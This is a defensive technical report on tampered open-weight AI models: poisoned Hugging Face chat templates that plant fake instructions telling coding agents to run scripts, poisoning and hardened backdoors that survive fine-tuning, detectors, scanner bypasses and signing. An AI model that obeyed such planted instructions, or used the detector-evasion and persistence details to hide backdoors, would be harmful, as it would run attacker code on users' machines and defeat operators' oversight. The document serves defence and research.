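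The second account, timdedid, published three models aimed at coding agents. If a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could follow that instruction without the user pasting anything.

The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads rather than infections, and one person can download a file several times. Copies of Mir2k's models from before November 26 had no active template. Even with the new template, loading the model did no harm by itself, because a user or an agent still had to run the command. 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the download count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed all five models on November 29.

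The scan covered templates and hidden data at the end of files. It could not have found a backdoor in the weights, so the count of five covers only one kind of tampering.

### How few examples a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

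An attacker who can overwrite a finished model can train their own copy on as many examples as they like. Using only a few still helps them, mainly because short training costs little and is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep needed only ten examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

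Adapters are just as easy to poison. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injection, which is hostile text meant to hijack a model. The attack aimed to get such text past the detector by putting the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples among 546 clean ones, and every time with 25. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed at about 95%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, about 15 examples were enough for the attack to work every time. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison.

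An attacker can also train a backdoor adapter once and then merge it with many useful adapters without further training, as *LoRATK* describes. Each merged adapter has the backdoor but keeps its useful skill, so people still have a good reason to download it.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Further training usually weakens a simple backdoor, but an attacker can prepare for it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into three coding models that made them upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. At first this worked on all 100 test prompts. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on examples of good work (fine-tuning) and then by rewarding solved tasks (reinforcement learning).

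Each backdoor also had a hardened version. For this version, the attacker trained the model further before release, to strengthen the link between trigger and action and make ordinary training less likely to undo it. This extra training didn't require the developer's data.

| Model size | Simple backdoor after fine-tuning | Simple backdoor after both stages | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor after both stages |
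| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all of the cleaning. The changes during reinforcement learning were only one or two prompts out of 100, too few to mean much.

The simple backdoor also made the largest model much worse at coding. The clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared that with the published score would have known something was wrong. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even without the backdoor, so it couldn't lower their scores.

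*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an even more persistent backdoor, which kept 99–100% persistence after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Simple backdoors fell below 30% in the same test. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoors, at a rate that depended on the insertion method.

None of this helps an operator who serves a downloaded model unchanged. A server that loads weights from a shared volume doesn't train them, so a backdoor in those weights stays fully effective.

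### How well detection works

If the publisher's original file is available, an operator can detect tampering by comparing the two files, without knowing what the change does. Backdoor detectors are for harder cases, where nobody has a trustworthy original or the publisher supplied the backdoor.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a scanner for backdoored models that doesn't need to know the trigger. It relies on their finding that these models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then collects the text fragments that keep recurring and tests which of them make the model behave strangely.

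The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same sentence. Those 41 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also caught five of six models with backdoors that insert security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. On a hub with millions of models, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

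The scanner looks for fixed phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave context-dependent triggers to later work. The laboratory adapter has such a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take another approach, tested mostly on 7-billion-parameter models. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Then they give both models thousands of other prompts and rank them by how much the two models differ. The clean model never learned the backdoor, so prompts close to the trigger should stand out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.91 for one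 backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, against 0.31 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17. A person still has to read the top prompts and decide what they mean. The researchers made sure the list included some prompts related to the triggers, so a list written without knowing the triggers might do worse.

For adapters, Lelle tested one detector that runs the model and one that only examines the weights. The first adds many different phrases to the start of test inputs and looks for sudden changes in the answers. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters in a group of 34, with no false alarms. It also worked on other models without adjustment, although one of its two measures failed completely for a differently worded trigger.

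The weight-based detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That comparison included only four clean adapters. Analysis of a safetensors file can reveal something about the behaviour its weights encode, contrary to Red Hat's claim, but an operator couldn't rely on this detector for an unfamiliar model.

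In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues point out that backdoor detectors with high accuracy on standard tests may be less reliable against backdoors planted differently from those in the tests.

Kaplan and Red Hat recommend watching what a model does instead of inspecting its weights. Origin sells a product that does this, and Red Hat sells related controls. An email to an address nobody typed is suspicious whatever caused it, so this approach should work against the laboratory adapter and the hijacked shopping agent. It wouldn't catch the false answer about Tesla, because the model only wrote a sentence and took no action a monitor could flag.

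## Can scanners find a tampered model file?

Model scanners catch most of the malicious files that attackers have used for years, but they miss many newer ones. Most scanners look for dangerous code in pickle files, so they don't detect when somebody has retrained the weights in a safetensors file. On a shared volume, somebody can also change a file after the scan.

### How a scanner judges a file

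A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It identifies the functions that the file would import and checks each name against a list. Some scanners flag only functions on a denylist of dangerous ones, while others flag any function that isn't on an allowlist of harmless ones.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that many ordinary library functions call a dangerous one internally, so a file can do harm without naming any function on a scanner's denylist. Allowlists tend to raise false alarms because each machine-learning library has its own functions that its models need, and the libraries keep changing.

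PickleScan and ModelScan, two open-source scanners, use denylists. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. Hugging Face's pickle scanner uses both and shows the user any function that is on neither list, which can leave the user with a hard decision. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a language model with more than a million downloads that this scanner marked as suspicious. They had to read the source code of the model's library to establish that it was harmless. Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who see many such warnings stop reading them.

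A runtime scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records what the process does, such as starting programs or contacting other machines. It doesn't depend on function names, but it can only report what happens during the test, so it misses code that waits for a certain date or input.

### What Hugging Face's warnings block

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The company's *Hub documentation* also lists its pickle scanner and outside scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) also lists VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs.

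If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face shows a warning on the model's page and advises the owner to remove the file. Its scanning guide doesn't mention blocking downloads. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls the warning "a little tag" next to the file. A download job never opens that page, and in 2024 Protect AI found that programs received no warning when they fetched flagged files. Hugging Face does take down malicious models after reports, as it did with the ARTEX account.

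A file without a warning hasn't necessarily passed a scan either. Scans can take a few minutes, and if a file has no label, its scan may be unfinished or may have failed. A scheduled job that fetches the newest version could copy the file before its scan finishes.

Operators can block models based on their scan labels. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule for the company's private registry that blocks any Hugging Face model unless its scan is complete and the result is "SAFE". The rule therefore also blocks models whose scans fail, which is the right choice because some malicious files make a scanner crash.

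Two other hubs, ModelScope and GitHub, have no scanner for models, so neither flagged the test models that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded. A fourth hub, OpenCSG, has one but didn't scan the uploads.

### Attacks that scanners missed

Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's pickle scanner and Protect AI's online service, starting with how pickles are packaged. A pickle can be inside an archive, a compressed file or several layers of both, and each library unpacks its files differently. The researchers found 22 ways to load packaged pickles across five libraries and tried each with a malicious command that every scanner recognises in a plain pickle. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.

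They then searched Python and three common libraries for functions that an attacker could misuse, and found 133. Protect AI's service, the best of the four, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. A language model wrote most of the demonstrations, and 104 of the 108 that passed an automatic test really worked. Finding more such functions therefore takes little effort, while denylist maintainers have to add each one after somebody discovers it.

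The packaging failures happen because a scanner and the program that loads the model can read the same file differently, and any difference may let a malicious file through. Liu and colleagues found nine kinds of malformed file that stopped a scanner with an error while the model still loaded, and seven of them worked against all four scanners. The security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face with damaged pickle files that PickleScan couldn't read properly.

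Protect AI responded by updating its service to cover some of the reported routes and functions, and Keras 3.9.0 closed one route. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but put off closing another for a year because a fix would have made the software unusable. The developers of TorchServe, PyTorch's serving system, considered a similar route an intended feature.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later ran newer scanner versions on 15 functions and 10 packaging tests, mostly from Liu and colleagues' work, and still found gaps. PickleScan caught 11 of the functions, ModelScan caught 7, Fickling caught all 15, and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, caught 14. These scores overstate the scanners' coverage, since the 15 included several functions that every denylist has long contained. On the packaging tests, the best scanner caught 5 of 10, and all four scanners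 missed all five compressed files.

Scanners also have gaps in formats other than pickle. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, report that hub scanners miss some attacks built from TensorFlow's legitimate functions. Ali and Case's results suggest that this is hard to fix because ModelScan and ModelAudit, which flagged some of these files, raised the same alarms for harmless models that used the same functions.

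### The ShadowPickle test

In Pradhan and colleagues' attacks, the dangerous function is in a separate Python package or file, which the victim installs or downloads along with the model. The pickle file only has to name the function. In one variant, the package replaces the code behind a function that scanners approve, so the name passes even an allowlist check.

The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each of three variants. They compared these with 3,000 popular text-generation models and tested 85 more malicious models from an earlier study of Hugging Face.

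| Tool | Method | New attacks caught (of 3,000) | Earlier malicious models caught (of 85) | Clean models flagged (of 3,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | Denylist | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 | 85 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | Allowlist, applied during loading | 2,039 | 85 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Runtime | 2,681 | 63 | 0 |

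Fickling's perfect score is of little use, because the tool also flagged 94% of the clean models. The zeros for PickleScan and ModelScan in the last column are partly due to the study's design. The researchers counted a model as clean only if Hugging Face's scanners, which include relatives of both tools, hadn't flagged it. In Kellas and colleagues' test, ModelScan flagged 16 of 252 clean models.

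Weights-only loading blocked all 2,000 models of the two simpler variants. It blocked only 39 of the 1,000 models that used a replaced function, and it blocked those for an unrelated reason. An adjusted version of this third variant got past weights-only loading every time. On Hugging Face, four of the five scanners missed samples of all three variants, and the site's own pickle scanner marked two of the three variants as suspicious.

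These attacks are harder to carry out against a server in a container than the table suggests. The server's Python packages normally come from its image, and an attacker who can write only to the model volume can't change the image. The variant that defeats weights-only loading would work only on a server that installs whatever packages a model's files list or loads packages from the volume. Among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models, 31 came with a file listing packages to install.

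Pradhan and colleagues also wrote a patch for weights-only loading, which they planned to send to PyTorch's developers. It checks that Python's built-in modules come from Python's own folders, and it raised the number caught from 2,039 to 3,000 without any new false alarms.

### PickleBall's alternative

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, works out which functions a library's models need and permits only those when a model loads, rather than trying to list every dangerous function. For example, if a library defines a class called Model, which contains a Tensor, and rebuilds each Tensor with a function called read_weights, PickleBall would permit read_weights and block functions the library's models don't need.

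1. PickleBall starts from Model in the library's source code and permits files to import it.
2. It sees that a Model contains a Tensor and examines that class next.
3. It sees that the library rebuilds a Tensor with read_weights, so it permits files to import and call that function.
4. It continues until it has examined every class that it came across.

If a file names an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and stops with an error when something tries to use it. A harmless model can therefore still load if it names an unlisted function but never uses it, such as one left over from training.

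Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (80%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 84 | 157 (62%) |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (94%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |

The tool's main drawback is that one harmless model in five failed to load or run. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, caused 44 of the 51 failures, mostly because their files refer to the same function under different names. Eleven of the 16 libraries had no failures. The analysis took a median of only 14 seconds per library, and loading became only about 2% slower. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

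The perfect score against malicious models is less certain. None of the 84 models was written to defeat PickleBall, and Ali and Case found that 16 of them do nothing worse than print text. PickleBall's lists of permitted imports are also broad. For the flair library, it allowed 1,186 classes and functions, although the tested models used only 34. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, but they know of no such attack. PickleBall's protection also depends on the library's code being safe, and it does not check the model's weights.

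Still, this approach suits an operator who serves models from a few known libraries and can test each one in advance. It would be much harder to use on a public hub, which has to accept models from every library.

### How many alarms are false?

Because malicious models are rare, even a scanner with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. The malspark scan found five malicious models in about 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories. Suppose those were the only ones, and a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean repositories. It would raise about 3,270 false alarms (3,270,000 × 0.001), and only one alarm in 655 would be real. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm would need about 546 hours to check them all.

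Existing scanners can have a false-alarm rate much higher than 0.1%. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 were malicious, for a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

The result depends heavily on the true share of malicious models, which is uncertain. The last column of this table again assumes a scanner that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

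| Sample from Hugging Face | Malicious | Per 100,000 | Share of alarms that would be real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| malspark's scan, November 2026 | 5 of 3.27 million | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| PyTorch and Keras models updated in 2025 | 23 of 77,974 | 29 | 23% |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 41 of 105,000 | 39 | 28% |
| Ali and Case, later scans to August 2026 | 105 of 224,164 | 47 | 32% |
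| Ali and Case, the 10,000 models above | 8 of 10,000 | 80 | 44% |

The second row comes from *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which covered only formats that can run code and left out models that need extra software. The malspark scan didn't check for dangerous pickles. Each count includes only what its tools could detect, and Hugging Face removes some malicious models before anyone counts them.

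Researchers also differ on what counts as malicious. Ali and Case single out two of their 41 models as real-world malware. If only those two count, the rate falls to about 2 per 100,000, and about 2% of the alarms are real.

A company's own volume may differ a lot from these samples. Strangers can't upload to it, so most volumes probably contain no malicious model. But an intruder who reaches one has targeted that company and could have tested the file against public scanners first. There are also fewer false alarms to check. On a volume with 200 models, a false-alarm rate of 5.6% means about 11 files, which one engineer can check in an afternoon.

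### Scanning before or after the copy

A scan on the hub covers only the hub's copy of a file. Suppose a job downloads a clean model to a shared volume on Monday, after both the hub and the company's registry have scanned it. On Tuesday a compromised notebook replaces the file on the volume. On Wednesday a server restarts and loads the new file. Both scans gave correct results, but neither scanner read the file the server loaded. The hub still shows the model as safe because a change on the company's volume isn't a commit to the hub.

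Old scan results can also be wrong about unchanged files. Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It used one of the packaging methods that Liu and colleagues had described. The site's scanners missed it for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face later removed the model from the site, but this didn't remove the downloaded copies. Rescanning a volume after each scanner update would help detect such files.

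| Where the scan happens | Changes it can't cover |
| --- | --- |
| On the hub | Anything after the download |
| In a private registry, when a model arrives | Anything after the registry hands the model out |
| In the download job, before the files reach the volume | Anything on the volume |
| On the volume, at set times | Anything between the last scan and the next load |
| In the server's pod, on a private copy | Changes to that copy before the server loads it |
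| In the loader itself | None, because the check is part of loading |

Scanning files on the shared volume leaves a gap between the scan and the load, during which an intruder can replace a file. If scans run hourly and an intruder replaces a file just after one, a server that restarts before the next scan will load the tampered file. An init container that scans the shared folder at startup shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the server reads the folder again after the scan. It is safer to copy the model to the pod's temporary volume, then scan and load that copy.

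Weights-only loading and PickleBall have no such gap, because they check each function the file references as the file loads. The list of permitted functions has to be stored where the intruder can't edit it, such as in the server's image. Neither tool helps if a server copies weights directly from another server's GPU, because there is no file to check.

### Why scan anyway?

Scanning a model takes little time. In Ali and Case's timings, the four static scanners took a median of at most 2.5 seconds per model, and ModelShield, their own runtime scanner, took 12.3 seconds. PickleScan and ModelScan caught 84 of the 85 earlier malicious models in Pradhan and colleagues' test, so an attacker who reuses a common method will probably fail.

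Static and runtime scanners also find different things. Of the eight malicious models among the 10,000, ModelShield caught five. Two of the others crashed before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. ModelShield also found malicious models that some static scanners had missed. ModelAudit, the best of them, caught 93% of the 41 found in the spring, and ModelScan 29%. (ModelShield's own score on those 41 is perfect by definition, because it found them.)

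On a private volume, the most useful scan may be a check of file types. If a company serves only safetensors models without custom code, any pickle or Python file in the model directory is suspicious. This check doesn't need a denylist of functions and should raise few false alarms. It would also catch malware outside the model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page that showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malicious code was in a Python script, loader.py, which a scanner that reads only pickle files would have missed.

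## Can hashes and signatures prove which model was loaded?

A hash check shows only whether a file is identical to one that somebody approved earlier. It can therefore catch retrained weights and other tampering that scanners miss, since scanners look for signs of harm in the file. The protection depends on which files the check covers, where the operator keeps the approved hashes, and whether a file can still change between the check and the load.

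### From one digest to a signed manifest

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight in a 140 GB file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Someone who has the right digest can therefore check a copy of the file from any source. But the digest has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to. If it is in a text file next to the weights, an attacker who replaces the weights can replace the digest too.

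Several files determine how a model behaves, so it needs several digests. Suppose a small language model consists of four files (the digests are invented and shortened):

| File | Digest |
| --- | --- |
| model.safetensors | 9c41… |
| config.json | 3f0a… |
| tokenizer.json | b7d2… |
| chat_template.jinja | 58ee… |

A list like this is called a manifest. The publisher signs it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

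If the publisher signs each file separately instead, an attacker can combine the new weights with an old chat template, and both signatures will be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the whole manifest, partly because separately signed files can get out of sync. The manifest still lists each file's digest, so a program can hash many files in parallel, or hash a very large file in parts. An operator can also check only the files they need, for example if a hub offers the same model as both safetensors and pickle. Deleting the unchecked files is then safer than leaving them where a server might load them.

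The next table shows what three kinds of check would catch if an attacker changed the example model.

| Change | Digest of the weights only | Manifest, extra files allowed | Manifest, extra files rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| New lines in the chat template | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A configuration that points to other code | Missed | Caught | Caught |
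| A fifth file that the server loads automatically | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last row matters because some programs load files that no other file mentions. Older versions of Diffusers, for example, ran a planted file called None.py. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* covers the same problem for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Strict verification should fail if somebody adds an unsigned file after signing. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option turns this check off, and NVIDIA advises against using it for production releases without a documented reason.

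Even a strict check covers only the folder it examines. Suppose an operator verifies a model folder called "fraud", and an intruder adds a folder called "fraud-test" beside it. The check passes, but NVIDIA's Triton loads both at its next start, because by default it loads everything in the model directory. Similarly, a signature over version folder 7 doesn't cover a new folder 8. The check has to cover the whole directory that the server searches. A publisher's signature covers only the publisher's own model, so the company running the server has to write and sign its own manifest for that directory.

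A company that adds its own adapter to a signed model folder breaks the publisher's signature. It can avoid this by keeping the adapter in a separate folder with its own signature. The compile cache is harder to cover with a signature because servers generate it themselves and publishers can't list its digests in advance.

### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that contains the manifest and the signature over it. This file is separate from the model, so OMS works with any kind of weights and doesn't change them. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

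Sigstore is meant to spare developers from having to protect a signing key for years. Signing works like this:

1. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated build system can use its own identity instead.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and soon expires.
3. The signing program hashes the model's files and signs the manifest.
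4. Sigstore records the event in a public log that only allows additions.

To verify the model, a user has to give the signer's identity and login provider they expect. This is essential because anyone with a GitHub account, including someone who publishes malware, can produce a valid Sigstore signature.

If a thief signs a model with a company's identity, the company can discover the misuse by finding an entry in the public log that it didn't make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for their own identity. The log entry doesn't stop anyone from loading the thief's model in the meantime.

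The same page lists the signing program as alpha software, an early stage of development. By default, the signature doesn't cover files related to Git, the version-control system. In December 2025, the developer ralphbean (2025) proposed also excluding files that hold signatures and later claims about the model, so that people could add claims without breaking the original signature. Each exclusion allows unsigned files to be added, although model servers don't normally load these kinds of files.

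Some large publishers already sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing set-ups. HiddenLayer, which helped design the format, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too. These announcements don't include figures for how many users verify the signatures.

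NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator can prevent this by saving the certificate once, checking it by another route and using the saved copy from then on. The NGC catalogue also marks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as signed, but NVIDIA's signature on the copy it published doesn't prove that the copy matches Meta's original.

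### Digests, tags and branches

Container registries have identified content by digest for years. They follow the Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards, under which each image or packaged model has a manifest that lists the digests of its parts. The manifest has its own digest, which changes if any part changes, so a deployment file can identify the exact contents with one short value.

A tag or a branch such as "main" does not guarantee fixed contents, because the commit it points to can change. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, `hf download` fetches the newest commit on "main" unless the user gives a revision, so an operator who wants fixed contents has to give a commit hash.

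KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* describes an init container that fetches a model package, optionally checks its signature and unpacks it for the server. KitOps is a tool that packages models for OCI registries. The examples use the tag "latest" for both the model and the container that checks it. With the check turned on, the server gets a model that the right person signed, but the tag could point to a different signed model tomorrow.

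An intruder can also misuse genuine signatures. Suppose a publisher releases version 1 of a model, finds that it leaks data, and releases version 2. Both have valid signatures. If an intruder copies version 1 over version 2, it will pass verification commands that check only the signer's identity, like those in Sigstore's guide. The intruder could also substitute a different model from the same publisher. A digest in the deployment file prevents both substitutions.

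A company that serves a few models and rarely changes them may not need signatures inside its own cluster. It can instead record the digest of each approved manifest in its deployment files, as long as those files are better protected than the model volume. Signatures are more useful when models change often or come from other organisations, because the expected signer identity stays the same from one release to the next.

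### Where the check happens

A check can run when a job downloads the model, when a pod starts, when the server loads a file, or every time a program reads from the disk. Tools exist for each of these points, but few are ready for general use.

| Tool | When it checks | Where the expected values come from | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `hf cache verify` | When someone runs it | Hugging Face | Part of Hugging Face's command-line tool |
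| Sigstore's model validation operator | Before the server's container starts | A signed manifest | Alpha |
| Triton's checksum agent | Before Triton loads a model | The model's own settings file | Example code |
| fs-verity | At every read | A digest that the operator has to supply | Part of Linux |

According to Hugging Face's documentation, `hf cache verify` compares local files, either in the cache or in an ordinary folder, with the checksums on Hugging Face. If any differ, it lists them and exits with an error, so a script can stop the deployment. By default, Hugging Face's code doesn't treat missing or extra files as errors, so the command would catch an edited chat template but not a planted `None.py`, unless the operator adds `--fail-on-extra-files`. It also can't detect a malicious commit by someone who has taken over the publisher's account, because it relies on Hugging Face's own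 records.

Sigstore's model validation operator automates the check on Kubernetes. An administrator writes a resource that specifies the model path, the signature path and the expected signer. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds an init container that verifies the model. If verification fails, the server's container never starts.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes this version as an early proof of concept. The version allows only one such resource per namespace and ignores pods without the label, so anyone who can create an unlabelled pod can skip the check. The example pod mounts the model's volume claim without a read-only flag. Sigstore also shows how to sign a model inside the cluster, from a pod that mounts the storage with write access and then sleeps indefinitely, which adds another possible writer. The signature covers whatever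 is on the volume at the time of signing, including any files already tampered with.

Red Hat includes the operator in its own signing product. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 list model signing as a Technology Preview, which Red Hat doesn't recommend for production. The notes for version 1.4 still list it that way, but Red Hat's security advisory *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026) calls the 1.4 command-line image for model signing a "GA release", meaning generally available. The command-line program may be further along than the rest, but anyone who needs support should ask Red Hat.

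Triton Inference Server's *Triton Checksum Repository Agent* describes an example add-on that checks files inside the server itself. The operator lists files and their expected checksums in the model's configuration, and Triton refuses to load the model if one doesn't match. But this configuration normally sits in the model's folder, so an attacker who can replace the weights can usually also edit the expected checksums or delete the lines that request the check. The add-on checks only the files the operator has listed, and it supports only MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same digest. Someone who supplies a harmless file for approval could therefore have prepared a malicious one with the same digest. The add-on is useful for detecting damaged files, but as written it offers little protection from an intruder who can write to the folder.

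The Sigstore operator avoids the problem of editable checksums even though its example keeps the signature on the same volume as the model. An intruder can delete or overwrite that signature, but can't make a new one under the expected identity. The trusted value is the identity, which is stored in the cluster's configuration.

### The check-to-use gap

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so hashing it at 2 GB/s takes 70 seconds. Suppose an init container hashes the files on a shared volume, and the server then loads them in the same order at the same speed.

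| Part of the model | Hashed at | Loaded at | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First byte | 0 seconds | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Middle | 35 seconds | 105 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Last byte | 70 seconds | 140 seconds | 70 seconds |

If the volume stays writable, an intruder has 70 seconds to change any given part after it has been checked, plus the time the server takes to start before it begins loading. The race condition in Diffusers left only about 0.3 seconds.

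The intruder can avoid writing 140 GB in that time by preparing an altered file elsewhere on the volume beforehand and then renaming it over the original. Renaming is almost instant whatever the file's size. Or they can edit the chat template, which is only a few kilobytes.

Faster hashing only partly reduces the time between hashing a byte and loading it. At 10 GB/s the check takes 14 seconds, but loading still takes 70. The first byte is now loaded 14 seconds after it is hashed, while the last byte, hashed at 14 seconds and loaded at 84, still has a gap of 70 seconds. Even an instant check would leave an average gap of 35 seconds, because the server would still take 70 seconds to load the files.

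Restarts can make the gap between checking and loading much longer. Kubernetes runs init containers when a pod starts, but it doesn't run them again when only the server's container crashes and restarts inside the same pod. A server that crashes after five days then loads files that were last checked five days earlier, a gap about 6,000 times as long. Servers that unload idle models and read them again later have the same problem without a crash.

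There are several ways to close the gap:

- **Check a private copy.** As with scanning, the init container can hash a copy on the pod's temporary volume, which the server then loads. Later changes to the shared file have no effect on this pod. The cost is disk space, since 20 servers would need 2.8 TB in total for this model.
- **Hash the bytes that the server uses.** The server reads each part of a file into memory, compares its digest with the manifest and uses that same memory for the model. It never goes back to the disk, so there is nothing left to swap. Sigstore's signing program can already produce digests for parts of files, but none of the serving systems in this report documents such a check for weights.
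- **Make the files unchangeable.** Storage that nobody can write to after the check removes the gap for every server at once. Linux can also do this for single files, with fs-verity.

### Checking every read with fs-verity

Fs-verity is a Linux feature that makes a file permanently read-only and checks its contents whenever a program reads them. The Linux kernel's *fsverity.rst* explains that Linux divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs these hashes into blocks of 128, hashes those blocks, and repeats until a single hash remains. This structure of hashes is called a Merkle tree, and its final hash depends on every byte in the file.

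For the 140 GB model, the lowest level of the tree has about 34 million hashes, and the whole tree takes up about 1.1 GB. To check one block of the file, Linux needs only that block and the four tree blocks above it. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of altered data.

Building the tree requires reading the whole file once. After that, a program can get the file's digest in constant time, so a server that starts later doesn't have to spend 70 seconds hashing the file.

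Fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name. An intruder can still delete the file or rename another one over it, and can turn on fs-verity for the replacement. Something therefore has to compare the file's digest with an approved value. If an init container does this, the intruder can still swap the file before the server opens it. The server can avoid this problem by opening the file first, checking the digest Linux reports for that open file, and then reading from it. Two other parts of Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) and Integrity Policy Enforcement, can require an approved digest or signature without changing the server.

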